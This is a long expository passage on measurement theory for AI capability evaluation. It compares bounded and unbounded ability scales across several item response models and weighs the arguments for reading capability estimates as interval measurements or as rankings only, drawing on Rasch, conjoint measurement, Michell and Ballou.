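Two recent layouts use different kinds of prior. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, studied entries to the Melting Pot contest, which tests how well groups of AI agents cooperate. The organisers had marked whether each of the contest's 51 scenarios had demands such as following a convention or returning a favour. The layout has seven abilities, one for each demand it uses, and each has a Beta(1,1) prior. As with ramps, each ability is the probability of meeting a demand that is either present or absent.

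For each of the seven demands, the layout uses the matching ability if the demand is present and a general "base chance" if it is absent. The expected score is the product of these seven numbers. For example, if an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 at following conventions, its expected score in a scenario that demands only following conventions is 0.5 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.37.

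The base chance has a Beta(5,1) prior, with a mean of 0.83, because Tešić and colleagues expected entries to do well when no cooperation was required. A beta prior can therefore encode an expectation as well as a range. High-scoring entries stood out for their base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions and reciprocating. This comparison covers only the entries whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well.

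In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used a capability scale with no upper limit. They profiled six AI systems on about 19,500 benchmark items, each rated from 0 to 5 for its demands on capabilities such as social cognition. Each extra level multiplies the difficulty by e, about 2.7. Capability is a positive number on the same scale as difficulty, and its logarithm has a normal prior with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8.

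This prior is centred on demand level 3 and gives a 0.6% chance that a system's capability lies above level 5, the top of the rating scale. Prunty and colleagues use logarithms because they have no limits and make the computation easier. They chose a prior that spreads broadly across the range of demands in their items, so the tasks still influenced the prior but did not set a maximum.

Tešić and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers, so the difference doesn't reflect two rival schools. A probability suits demands that are either present or absent, while graded demands can continue past the hardest one tested. The papers show that an evaluator can profile a single system from known demands with or without a ceiling on the capability scale, though two papers are too few to show a trend.

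Doing without a population has a drawback in both cases. Prunty and colleagues point out that data from one system can't show whether the system struggles with a kind of task because it lacks a capability or because the task depends more on that capability. So they gave every capability the same weight and fixed the steepness of the curve in advance.

### Ability and difficulty on the same bounded scale

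Many AI systems return a probability instead of a plain right or wrong answer. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, designed a model for such continuous responses in which a test-taker's ability θ and an item's difficulty δ both lie between 0 and 1. Both have Beta(1,1) priors by default. Discrimination a has a normal prior with mean 1, and the expected response is

1 / (1 + (δ/(1−δ))^a × (θ/(1−θ))^(−a))

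As in the logistic model, the expected response is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. On an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, the expected response equals the ability, so a test-taker with ability 0.9 has an expected response of 0.90. If the discrimination is 2, it rises to 0.99, and if the discrimination is 0.5, it falls to 0.75. As long as discriminations are positive, the expected response on every item of intermediate difficulty approaches 0 as ability approaches 0, and 1 as ability approaches 1.

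The formula comes from comparing ability and difficulty by their ratio, as statisticians do with probabilities. The model draws each response from a beta distribution with parameters (θ/δ)^a and ((1−θ)/(1−δ))^a. For an ability of 0.8, a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, the parameters are 1.6 and 0.4, so the mean is 0.8.

The β³-IRT paper gives two main reasons for the bounded scale. People can read abilities and difficulties on one familiar range without interpreting extreme values, and the model allows more shapes of response curve. The curve is the usual S when discrimination is above 1, but it is steep near both ends and flatter in the middle when discrimination is between 0 and 1. When the authors fitted the model to students' answers in 33 online courses, about 46% of questions had discriminations between −1 and 1, where the curve isn't S-shaped. The variety of shapes is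 weaker evidence for a bounded scale than it may seem, because the formula becomes an ordinary logistic curve when ability and difficulty are expressed in log-odds.

Discriminations can also be negative, which means that abler test-takers do worse on the item. Negative discriminations can help to find faulty data, but they also make it unclear which end of the scale is the top. If we replace every ability and difficulty x by 1 − x and reverse the sign of every discrimination, all the expected responses stay the same. A Beta(1,1) prior is symmetric, so it can't determine which end is the top. The paper relies instead on a prior that favours positive discriminations and a fitting procedure that updates discriminations separately.

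The priors for the students' abilities also weren't the defaults. Each ability came from a beta distribution whose parameters were that student's numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A student with 30 right and 10 wrong would have Beta(30,10), with a mean of 0.75. That is a sensible starting point for a fit, but it isn't strictly a prior, since it already uses the test results.

### Bounded responses and bounded ability

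The "beta" in a model's name may refer to the distribution of the responses, the ability or both. A beta distribution bounds the ability scale only when it describes the ability.

Noel and Dauvier's 2007 model, as the β³-IRT paper presents it, bounds responses but not ability. It draws each response from a beta distribution with parameters e^((θ−δ)/2) and e^(−(θ−δ)/2), where θ is ability and δ is difficulty. The mean is σ(θ − δ), the Rasch formula. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the parameters are 2.72 and 0.37 and the expected response is 0.88. If ability exceeds difficulty by 20, the expected response is almost exactly 1, the maximum.

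The same is true of Beta-IRT, a recent model that Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used in *Item Response Scaling Laws* to study how language models improve with training. The response data were the probabilities that 6,612 training checkpoints gave to the correct choices on 37,682 questions. A beta distribution describes how these probabilities scatter, but its mean is the usual logistic function of ability minus difficulty.

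An unbounded ability was practical for the *Scaling Laws* paper, which found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A straight line would eventually go past the end of any scale that stopped at 1. The paper also says that the logistic form keeps ability and difficulty interpretable. But β³-IRT uses a scale from 0 to 1 for ease of interpretation too, so interpretability evidently doesn't favour either side by itself.

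All four combinations occur in practice:

| Model | Responses | Ability scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter logistic | pass or fail | unbounded |
| Animal-AI layout | pass or fail | bounded |
| Noel and Dauvier's model, Beta-IRT | between 0 and 1, beta-distributed | unbounded |
| β³-IRT, Melting Pot layout | between 0 and 1, beta-distributed | bounded |

### From ignorance to mastery

The most ambitious bounded design is the Cognitive Trait Model, which Choi proposed in 2022 and extended in 2026. Its ability scale runs from 0, the *ignorance level*, at which a person succeeds on none of the tasks in a defined domain, to 1, the *mastery level*, at which a person succeeds on all of them.

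To get a response curve that fits these definitions, Choi takes the part of a logistic curve between θ = 0 and θ = 1, shifts it down until it starts at 0, and stretches it until it ends at 1:

P(θ) = [σ(α(θ − β)) − σ(−αβ)] / [σ(α(1 − β)) − σ(−αβ)]

α controls steepness and β controls location, much like discrimination and difficulty. These α and β are unrelated to the two parameters of a beta distribution. Ability and location both have Beta(2,2) priors.

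A variant drops the mastery level. It requires only that P(0) = 0 and lets the curve approach 1 as ability increases without limit. The denominator then becomes σ(αβ). For an item with α = 5 and β = 0.5, the three curves give these probabilities of success:

| Ability | Logistic | Cognitive Trait Model | Variant with a zero and no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 13% | 12% |
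| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 87% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 99% | off the scale | 99% |

The case for this construction comes from teaching. A teacher wants to know how far a student has come and how far there is to go, and a position relative to the average student measures neither. In the logistic model, a student is certain to fail every task only at minus infinity, and nobody can measure a distance from there. Choi moves this level to 0, an ability that a person can have. On multiple-choice tests, a student at 0 does no better than guessing.

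An ability of 0.62 is then "62% of mastery", which doesn't mean that the person can do 62% of the tasks. In Choi's analysis of five questions from a law school admission test, a person at 0.50 would get 78% of them right on average, or 67% with the effect of guessing removed. Once guessing is set aside, ability and the share of tasks a person can do have to agree only at the ends of the scale.

Choi regards the zero as more fundamental than the ceiling and classifies the variant without a ceiling as a ratio scale, on which one person could be twice as far from ignorance as another. A true zero isn't enough to establish such ratios. Squaring every ability would keep zero at zero but turn "twice as far" into "four times as far", and the model would fit the data equally well once the item curves were adjusted. Choi uses the variant only to describe how learning progresses over time and doesn't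 fit it as a model of ability.

### Does a ceiling claim too much?

The main objection to a mastery level is that it treats the set of tasks as complete. Suppose a domain consists of twenty kinds of programming task and a system can do all of them, so its ability is 1. If the evaluators then add five harder kinds that the system can't do, it no longer meets the definition of mastery. The scores of weaker systems also need a new interpretation, because their distance from mastery has changed. Choi accepts that the ceiling assumes a complete set of tasks. The zero doesn't depend on this assumption, because a system that fails every task stays at 0 when new tasks are added, provided it fails those too.

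The objection is weaker for the other bounded scales in use. The probability of coping with a ramp can't exceed 1, whatever tasks come later. If Animal-AI's designers added rewards up to 8 units away, a navigation ability of 2.5 would still mean an even chance of success at 2.5 units, although it would now be 31% of the way up the scale instead of 47%. Only the estimates for agents near the old limit of 5.3 would need much revision, because the old tasks couldn't show how far beyond it those agents could go.

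Choi replies that every test score depends on something, and that it is better to state what. A percentage score depends on its items and an item-response ability depends on its reference group, but these usually go unmentioned. A bounded score depends on its domain, and its definition includes that domain. Others can check a claim that someone has reached 62% of mastery in twenty listed competencies.

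This is a good reply when a domain has an agreed boundary, such as an exam syllabus. It is less convincing for general reasoning or research ability, because nobody can list all the tasks. An evaluator can still choose a list, but a system that masters it may be far from mastering what people mean by the capability.

One of Choi's own simulations also gives reason to doubt that an ability of 1 means mastery of the tasks in the test. Choi split a bank of 40 items into an easier and a harder half, then fitted the model to each half separately for the same population. The average person got 72% of the easier half right and 28% of the harder half. If 1 meant mastery, estimated abilities should have been much closer to 1 on the easier half, but they averaged 0.503 on the easier half and 0.497 on the harder one.

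This is desirable in one respect, since an easy test and a hard test should give the same person the same ability. It also means that something other than the chosen tasks fixed the scale, and Choi concludes that it was the prior. Beta(2,2) has a mean of 0.5, and the fit adjusted the items' parameters until the population's average ability matched that mean.

A second simulation confirmed this by changing the population instead. Choi placed the same 200 people in increasingly able groups and refitted the model each time. Their true abilities stayed the same, but their estimates moved by 69% of the spread of scores. The bounded scale therefore depended on the population, although this wasn't stated, and so did the scale it was meant to improve on. Choi proposes fixing the item parameters after the first calibration so that later groups can't move the two ends of the scale. Unbounded scales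 need similar anchoring to keep their zero in place.

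## The case for reading capability estimates as interval measurements

The distances on a capability scale need justification, whether or not the scale has fixed ends. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), item response theory puts ability estimates on an interval scale because it works with log-odds. Zhou and colleagues mention this reading and the objection that any increasing transformation of the abilities gives an equally valid model. The full argument for the interval reading has to answer that objection, and it starts from the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination.

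### Using a harder task to compare gaps

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, θ − b, so the ability gap between two agents equals the logarithm of their odds ratio and is the same on every item. In the earlier example, agents A, B and C succeeded on a reference task 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, so the gap was 1.39 between A and B and 1.56 between B and C.

That example left open whether log-odds are the right units, but a second, harder task can help answer this. Suppose B succeeds on it half the time, as A does on the reference task. The extra difficulty then exactly offsets B's lead over A. If C succeeds on the harder task 80% of the time, as B does on the reference task, the same extra difficulty offsets C's lead over B, so the two leads are equal. If C does better than 80%, C's lead over B is larger than B's lead over A. The Rasch model predicts that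 C will succeed on the harder task 83% of the time.

This comparison uses only the order of success rates, so it doesn't rely on log-odds. It assumes, however, that the extra difficulty has the same effect as lowering every agent's ability by the same amount.

Any rescaling of the abilities that keeps the form "ability minus difficulty" must keep equal gaps equal. Squaring fails, for example, because abilities of 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced but their squares, 1, 4 and 9, are not. With enough agents and tasks to compare all the gaps, only the origin and the unit can be chosen freely, so the scale is an interval scale.

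Writing the Rasch model as a subtraction is still a choice. If we raise e to the power of every ability and difficulty, the model becomes odds = ability ÷ difficulty, and the three agents have abilities of 1, 4 and 19. Wright and Linacre (1989) describe this conversion to a ratio scale as a simple arithmetical operation in *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*. "B leads A by 1.39" and "B has four times A's ability" express the same fact. But the gaps on the new scale are 3 and 15, so anyone reporting the size of a difference has to say which form they used.

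The argument does not require a normal distribution, because the comparison with the harder task works for any three agents, however abilities are distributed in the population. By contrast, *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory* (Stemler and Naples, 2021) explains the equal intervals of the log-odds scale by assuming that knowledge follows a normal curve, so that going from 90 to 92 correct answers out of 100 takes more knowledge than going from 50 to 52.

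### Conjoint measurement

Weight is easy to establish as a quantity because two lumps of clay joined together weigh the sum of their separate weights. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, recall that people once concluded that psychological scales could only be ordinal because psychology has no such joining operation.

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require joining. Their theory of *additive conjoint measurement* covers outcomes that depend on two factors, such as a success rate that depends on the agent and the item. The theory gives conditions under which some increasing function of the success rate equals a contribution from the agent plus a contribution from the item. We can check the main condition, *double cancellation*, using only the order of the success rates.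 It takes three agents and three items. Here are the success rates that the Rasch model gives for items with difficulties of 2, 0 and −2:

| Agent | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| B | 35% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 72% | 95% | 99% |

A does better on the medium item than B does on the hard one (50% against 35%), so the difficulty gap between the hard and medium items is larger than B's lead over A. B does better on the easy item than C does on the medium one (97% against 95%), so the gap between the medium and easy items is larger than C's lead over B. The two gaps together must therefore be larger than C's lead over A. This implies that A should do better on the easy item than C does on the hard one, and the results agree (88% against 72%).

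The algebra explains the name. Let A, B and C stand for the agents' contributions, and x, y and z for those of the hard, medium and easy items. The first two comparisons are

A + y > B + x
B + z > C + y

Adding them gives A + y + B + z > B + x + C + y. B and y cancel, which leaves A + z > C + x.

Suppose C's success rate on the hard item is 92% instead of 72%. The agents are still in the same order on every item, and the items are in the same order for every agent. But A's 88% on the easy item is now lower than C's 92% on the hard one, so double cancellation fails. No increasing transformation of the percentages can fix this, because it would keep 88% below 92%. A table can therefore order agents and items consistently without fitting any additive scale.

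Double cancellation alone doesn't guarantee an additive scale. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter on psychometrics, describes two further conditions. *Solvability* means that for any agent's result on an item, there is another item on which a second agent would do equally well. The *Archimedean condition* means that no gap is infinitely larger than another. Larger tables must also meet more complicated cancellation conditions. If all these conditions hold, abilities and difficulties are both on interval scales with a common unit.

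### The Rasch model as a probabilistic version

Luce and Tukey's theory is deterministic, so a single unexpected result can contradict it. Perline and colleagues present the Rasch model as a probabilistic version of the theory. The model replaces fixed outcomes with success probabilities, which become additive when converted to log-odds.

They checked this on nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a history of drug use, and on the results of 1,094 Danish military recruits on part of an intelligence test. They grouped people by total score and used the proportion of each group that passed an item as the group's success rate on that item. In the more demanding form of the double cancellation test, 24% of the testable 3×3 tables failed for the prisoners and 11% for the recruits, compared with 0.2% to 2.6% in an earlier study that they use as a baseline. Some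 failures must be due to chance, but they had no way to calculate how many.

They also ran a program that searched for the increasing transformation that made each table as additive as possible, without restricting it to log-odds. Its ability estimates correlated with those from the Rasch model at 0.997 for the prisoners and 0.990 for the recruits. Log-odds were therefore close to the best additive spacing, even for the prisoners, whose data weren't very additive. This is good evidence for log-odds, but it depends partly on the model, because grouping people by total score is justified only if the Rasch model holds.

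Wright and Linacre go further and call the Rasch model the only possible formula for turning counts into linear measures. Additivity alone doesn't support this claim, since a normal-curve model with equal discriminations is also additive. The Rasch model is unique only if we also require that a person's total score contain all the information about ability. Wright and Linacre do insist that users recheck the fit whenever they collect new data.

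### What unequal discriminations do to a gap

In the two-parameter model, the log-odds gap between two agents is the ability gap multiplied by the item's discrimination. B's lead of 1.39 over A then has a different effect on each kind of item:

| Discrimination | Gap in log-odds | B's odds divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 16 |

This is also how C could score 92% on the hard item. If that item had a difficulty of 1.7 and a discrimination of 2, A, B and C would succeed on it 3%, 35% and 92% of the time. It would be harder than the original hard item for A, about as hard for B and easier for C. Stemler and Naples object to the two-parameter model because response functions can cross in this way. The items no longer have a single order of difficulty, so the scale may not mean the same thing for everyone.

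The comparison with a harder task also fails. Suppose B again succeeds on the harder task half the time. C would succeed 96% of the time if the task's discrimination were 2, but only 69% of the time if it were 0.5. Since B succeeds 80% of the time on the reference task, C's lead over B would be the larger gap in the first case and the smaller one in the second.

Salzberger concludes in *Does the Rasch Model Convert an Ordinal Scale into an Interval Scale?* (2010) that fit to a model with estimated discriminations can't support the hypothesis that ability is a quantity. That is probably too strong, because discrimination multiplies all the gaps on an item equally and so doesn't change their ratio. Someone who already accepts the logistic curve can still compare ability gaps, but needs some other reason for accepting it.

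Guessing has a similar effect. If agents can guess the hard item correctly a quarter of the time, A's success rate rises from 12% to 34% and B's from 35% to 51%. Their log-odds gap on that item falls from 1.39 to 0.72, although neither agent's ability has changed. This matters in practice because many AI benchmarks are multiple-choice.

### Does the noise do the work?

The psychologist Joel Michell is the best-known critic of the interval reading. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he describes each attempt at an item as ability plus a random error, with success if the total reaches the item's difficulty. Without the error, a person would pass every item up to their ability and fail every harder one. Suppose A fails two items, B passes one of them and C passes both. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would fit these results, but so would 0, 1 and 100.

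Removing the error from a test would thus remove all its information about distances. This is called the *Rasch paradox*. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) argues that it is a real problem. In his view, psychometricians get their measurements from what they know least about, the shape of the error.

The three agents show how much the shape can matter. Their success rates on the reference task are compatible with several kinds of error, each of which implies different gaps:

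| Shape of the error | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | First gap divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.56 | 0.89 |

If we assume uniform error, the capability estimates are just the success probabilities. Normal and logistic errors produce curves that are hard to tell apart by eye, but which capability gap is larger depends on which one we assume. If we had only the reference task, Michell's objection would be decisive.

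More tasks provide more evidence about the shape of the error. On the harder task that B passes half the time, C should succeed 65% of the time if the error is uniform, 79% if it is normal and 83% if it is logistic. If all the tasks have the same discrimination, an evaluator can test which prediction is closest. Michell accepts that something like this is possible, since he says that when the shape of the error is unknown, test results support at best an order unless the cancellation conditions hold. The paradox therefore undermines a scale based on an assumed curve, but not one that has passed cancellation tests.

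Andrew Kyngdon raised a related objection, that conjoint measurement is supposed to start from observable relations and the Rasch model doesn't. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agree that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce conjoint measurement, but think that it could in principle. They say whether it does depends on what one accepts as an observable relation, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

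The objection is less serious for AI agents. Perline and colleagues noted that we could estimate a person's chance of passing an item by giving them the same item repeatedly, if their responses were independent, but dismissed this as impossible. Evaluators can restart an AI agent and run it on the same task as many times as their budget allows, provided its outputs vary between runs. They can then check fairly directly whether C succeeds more often on one task than B does on another. But the differences may be small, and separating 83% from 80% by two standard errors would take about 1,800 runs of each agent.

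### Does a good fit show that ability is a quantity?

Michell's broader complaint, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), is that psychologists accept the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing it, and hardly notice that it is a hypothesis. In his 2004 article, he adds that researchers often discard items that fit badly, and that a model can fit even when the attribute has only an order. For example, the Rasch model has fitted responses to items based on Piaget's theory of child development, which Michell describes as non-quantitative.

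Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept the complaint for classical test theory, which splits a score into a true score and an error in a way that no data could contradict. They reject it for item response theory, because researchers regularly test its models against data and reject those that don't fit. A test of fit can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, since it also tests the assumptions of a single ability and a particular curve. But Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that no scientific hypothesis is tested in isolation. They also note that the Rasch model has the additive structure that Michell asks for.

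Michell replies that when a model fails, textbook writers blame the items or the number of abilities, and never consider that the attribute might not be a quantity. He has the better case on what a good fit shows. For the prisoners, the Rasch model's overall fit statistic was 0.91, where 1 is expected and higher values mean a worse fit. Perline and colleagues called this fit "really too good", yet almost a quarter of the cancellation tests failed. But Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that item response theory does not prevent researchers from testing additivity.

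Such tests aren't yet reliable. *Measurement Theory* describes a 2026 study by Degobi and colleagues that compared an order-only model, which requires only a consistent order of people and items, a model that also requires additivity, and the Rasch model. The researchers first simulated data from a Rasch model, so additivity was true. For some of the longer pass-or-fail tests, three of their four statistical criteria still tended to favour the order-only model. They also analysed 45 language questions from a Brazilian school examination. With 500 students, two criteria favoured the order-only model and two the Rasch model. With 4,639 students, three favoured the order-only model. Given the simulations, the examination results are weak evidence against additivity.

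*Measurement and Mind* raises a more radical objection, that the Rasch model's numbers may form an interval scale while the mental attribute behind them is only ordered. How much this objection matters depends on what "capability" means. If it means a tendency to succeed on tasks, additive success rates are evidence about the capability itself. If it means something inside the system that causes success, equal steps in θ need not correspond to equal steps in that cause.

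### What AI test data would have to show

The interval case depends on several assumptions about AI test data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lists some general ones: the items measure a single ability, responses are independent once we know that ability, each item fits the statistical model, and items work the same way for different groups of AI models. The Rasch version also assumes that items have equal discriminations and that lucky guesses are rare.

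Equal discrimination looks doubtful for language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination on safety benchmarks, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a wider range, from 0.27 to 8.11. A half-unit lead in ability would multiply the odds by 1.14 on the least discriminating item and by 58 on the most discriminating. The two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

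Ability estimates from the two models nevertheless correlated at 0.977. If we predict one set from the other with a straight line, the typical error is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Switching models would mostly preserve large differences between systems, but it could easily change which of two similar gaps is larger.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. The two-parameter model fitted most of their 53 datasets better than the Rasch model did, as expected from a more flexible model. They also compared how questions ranked on difficulty and discrimination across languages, scoring agreement as 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for chance. On the mathematics benchmark, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

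Estimation error doesn't seem to explain the low figure, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language. Translating a question can evidently change both its discrimination and the log-odds gap between two models on it.

Additivity also fails if some language models are especially good at certain kinds of question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a statistical model that allows for this by placing language models and questions on a shared map. The chance of success depends on the distance between the two, as well as on the language model's overall performance and the question's difficulty. A coding specialist might therefore beat a stronger general model on programming questions. Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model with positive discriminations can represent this, because both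 predict that the abler system is more likely to succeed on every question.

Researchers mostly don't aim for additivity. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses the two-parameter model, and Epoch AI's index gives each benchmark its own slope. There also seems to be no published study applying cancellation tests to language models. This is consistent with Perrier's complaint that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory.

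An evaluator could select tasks with similar discriminations, then run several agents on them many times and check double cancellation. To address Michell's worry about discarded items, the evaluator should use agents whose results were not used to select the tasks. Even if the tasks passed, the interval scale would cover only those tasks, and the evaluator would still have to show that they represent the capability of interest.

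## The case for reading capability estimates as rankings only

Even if a Rasch model fits a test perfectly, an evaluator can space the abilities differently and get the same predictions. Critics of the interval reading conclude that test results can rank systems but can't measure the distances between them.

### Many spacings, one set of predictions

Suppose P(θ) is an item's response function and g is any strictly increasing function, so that a higher θ always gives a higher g(θ). We replace every ability θ by g(θ), and every response function by

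P*(x) = P(g⁻¹(x))

where g⁻¹ reverses g. A system's probability of success on the item is now

P*(g(θ)) = P(g⁻¹(g(θ))) = P(θ)

which is the same as before. This holds for every system and every item, so the probability of any set of results is also the same. Testing more systems on more items can't show which version is right, because the two versions never make different predictions.

For example, g can be the exponential function, the conversion that gave agents A, B and C abilities of 1, 4 and 19. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, writes the converted Rasch model as

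P = ability / (ability + difficulty)

The reference task now has a difficulty of 1, and the agents succeed on it with probabilities 1/2, 4/5 and 19/20. A task with an old difficulty of 2 has a new difficulty of e², or about 7.39, and the agents succeed on it 12%, 35% and 72% of the time. Both sets of probabilities match the original model.

Using σ as g puts the same abilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The success formula is then β³-IRT's formula for expected responses, with discrimination set to 1.

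| Scale | A | B | C | Gap from A to B divided by gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0.89 |
| exp(θ) | 1 | 4 | 19 | 0.20 |
| σ(θ) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

All three scales give the same success rates on every task and the same order of agents, but which gap between agents is larger, and by how much, depends on the scale.

The psychometrician Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, made practical use of this freedom. In six sets of test data, harder items tended to have higher discriminations, which Lord considered a nuisance. Stretching the upper part of the ability scale makes the curves of hard items less steep, so a suitable transformation removes the correlation. The education researcher Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reports Lord's new scale as proportional to

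−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

On this scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is 2.9 times as large as the step from θ = −2 to θ = −1. Ballou quotes Lord, who saw no firm basis for preferring the old scale to the new one.

Birnbaum points out that we can choose any increasing curve for one item, and that this choice defines the ability scale. The curves of all the other items are then a matter of fact. If we define ability as the success rate on the reference task, our three agents have abilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and the curve for the harder task has to pass through 12%, 35% and 72% at those points. The claim that some scale makes every item's curve logistic with the same steepness is therefore factual, and test results could contradict it. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of capability.

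### Is the simplest formula the right one?

The ratio form of the Rasch model is at least as simple as the logistic form, since it needs only addition and division. Choosing the scale with the simplest formula, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, would therefore not favor the logistic scale. Even the simplest formula may be convenient without describing how much capability separates two systems.

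The two forms imply different types of scale. In the logistic form, we can add a constant to every ability and difficulty without changing the formula, but we can't multiply them by one, so the unit seems fixed and the zero arbitrary. In the ratio form, we can multiply but not add, so the zero seems fixed and the unit arbitrary. One way to resolve this is to consider every transformation that preserves the model's fit, even if it changes the formula. These transformations include all increasing functions, so by this test the scale is ordinal.

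A good fit to the Rasch model can't by itself show that capability estimates are interval measures, because the ratio form of the model fits exactly as well as the logistic form. *Does the Rasch Model Convert an Ordinal Scale into an Interval Scale?* disagrees and holds that a good fit allows us to infer interval measures from counts of correct answers.

But if this test shows that ability is only ordinal, it also shows that length is only ordinal, which nobody believes. Suppose we record the square of every length. Rods of 3 and 4 metres are recorded as 9 and 16, and the two laid end to end as 49. If we also change the rule for joining rods, so that we add the square roots of the recorded numbers and square the result, every prediction about rods is still correct.

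Ballou's objection to the ordinal argument is that we can't say which changes to a scale are allowed until we have said what information the scale should preserve. Any increasing function is allowed if the scale only has to preserve the fit, but only linear changes are allowed if it also has to show two leads as equal whenever the same change of task offsets both, as in conjoint measurement.

The invariance argument is correct about what fit can establish, but it doesn't rule out an interval scale based on an additional rule. For length, such a rule is useful because people often need to know how far things reach when placed end to end. It is less clear that people who ask how much more capable one system is than another want to know how much task difficulty would have to change to offset the difference.

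### Two interval scales for the same workers

Ballou uses an invented factory to show that a further rule may not be unique. Thirty workers rotate among thirty machines, and the firm knows only the daily output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs satisfy the conditions for an additive scale and gives each worker a productivity score. A production engineer then times the workers with a stopwatch. The engineer finds that output equals the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and so uses the worker's share to measure productivity.

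The theorist's score is the natural logarithm of the engineer's. If three workers are on task 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the engineer finds gaps of 20 and 30 percentage points, while the theorist finds two equal gaps of 0.41, because each worker is on task 1.5 times as much as the one before. Both are at least interval scales, and the firm has to decide which kind of difference it cares about.

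Test scores may involve the same choice. On a Rasch scale, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 more units of ability on any item, easy or hard. Ballou described two pupils to 108 faculty members and graduate students at a school of education. Each pupil could answer two questions out of seven, but one pupil's questions were about simple addition and subtraction, while the other's covered topics such as fractions, algebra and solid geometry. Ballou asked which pupil would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven.

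According to the Rasch scale, both pupils need the same increase in ability. Only 15 people gave that answer, while 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said there was no definite answer. Ballou admits that this wasn't a scientific survey and that some people seem to have thought about study time. But those responses support the point about the factory, since study time is another reasonable way to compare amounts of learning.

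### What rescaling did to school test scores

Education researchers have measured how much the choice of spacing matters. In 1981, an American reading test scaled with item response theory showed an average gain of 91 points between first and second grade but only 5 between eleventh and twelfth. Either older pupils learn much less in a year or the scale compresses high scores. We can't determine which from the pupils' answers, for the reason Lord gave.

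Ballou took the Rasch-scaled mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in grades 2 to 8 in a southern US state and looked for a rescaling that would make the median pupil gain the same number of points every year. A gently curved quadratic function of the original scores came very close. Ballou then divided the number of points a pupil had to gain to stay at the 90th percentile in the next grade by the number needed to stay at the 10th.

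| Grades | Original scale | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.62 | 3.50 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |

Between second and third grade, high scorers gained slightly less than low scorers on the original scale and almost eight times as much on the new one. A modest change in the scale's spacing, which leaves every pupil's rank the same, can therefore reverse a conclusion about who is learning faster. Ballou doesn't claim that pupils learn equal amounts every year.

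This matters for *value-added* ratings, which judge teachers by their pupils' progress. Ballou rated 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in one district in two ways. The conventional rating used a regression to compare each teacher's pupils with others who had similar scores the year before. The other rating used only the order of scores. Ballou paired each of the teacher's pupils with every pupil elsewhere in the district who had been in the same tenth of the previous year's scores. He counted a pair as +1 if the teacher's pupil now scored higher, −1 if the other pupil did, and 0 for a tie. The average is called *Somers' d*, and no increasing transformation of the scores can change it.

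Each rating put 59 teachers in the top quarter, and 47 teachers were in both groups. If the top quarter earned a bonus, 24 teachers would get it under one rating but not the other. Three teachers moved from the top quarter to the bottom. This is weaker evidence about spacing than the rescaled growth figures, because the two ratings also measure different things. A few pupils with very large gains can raise an average a lot, but in the rating based on pairs they can win only the pairs they are in.

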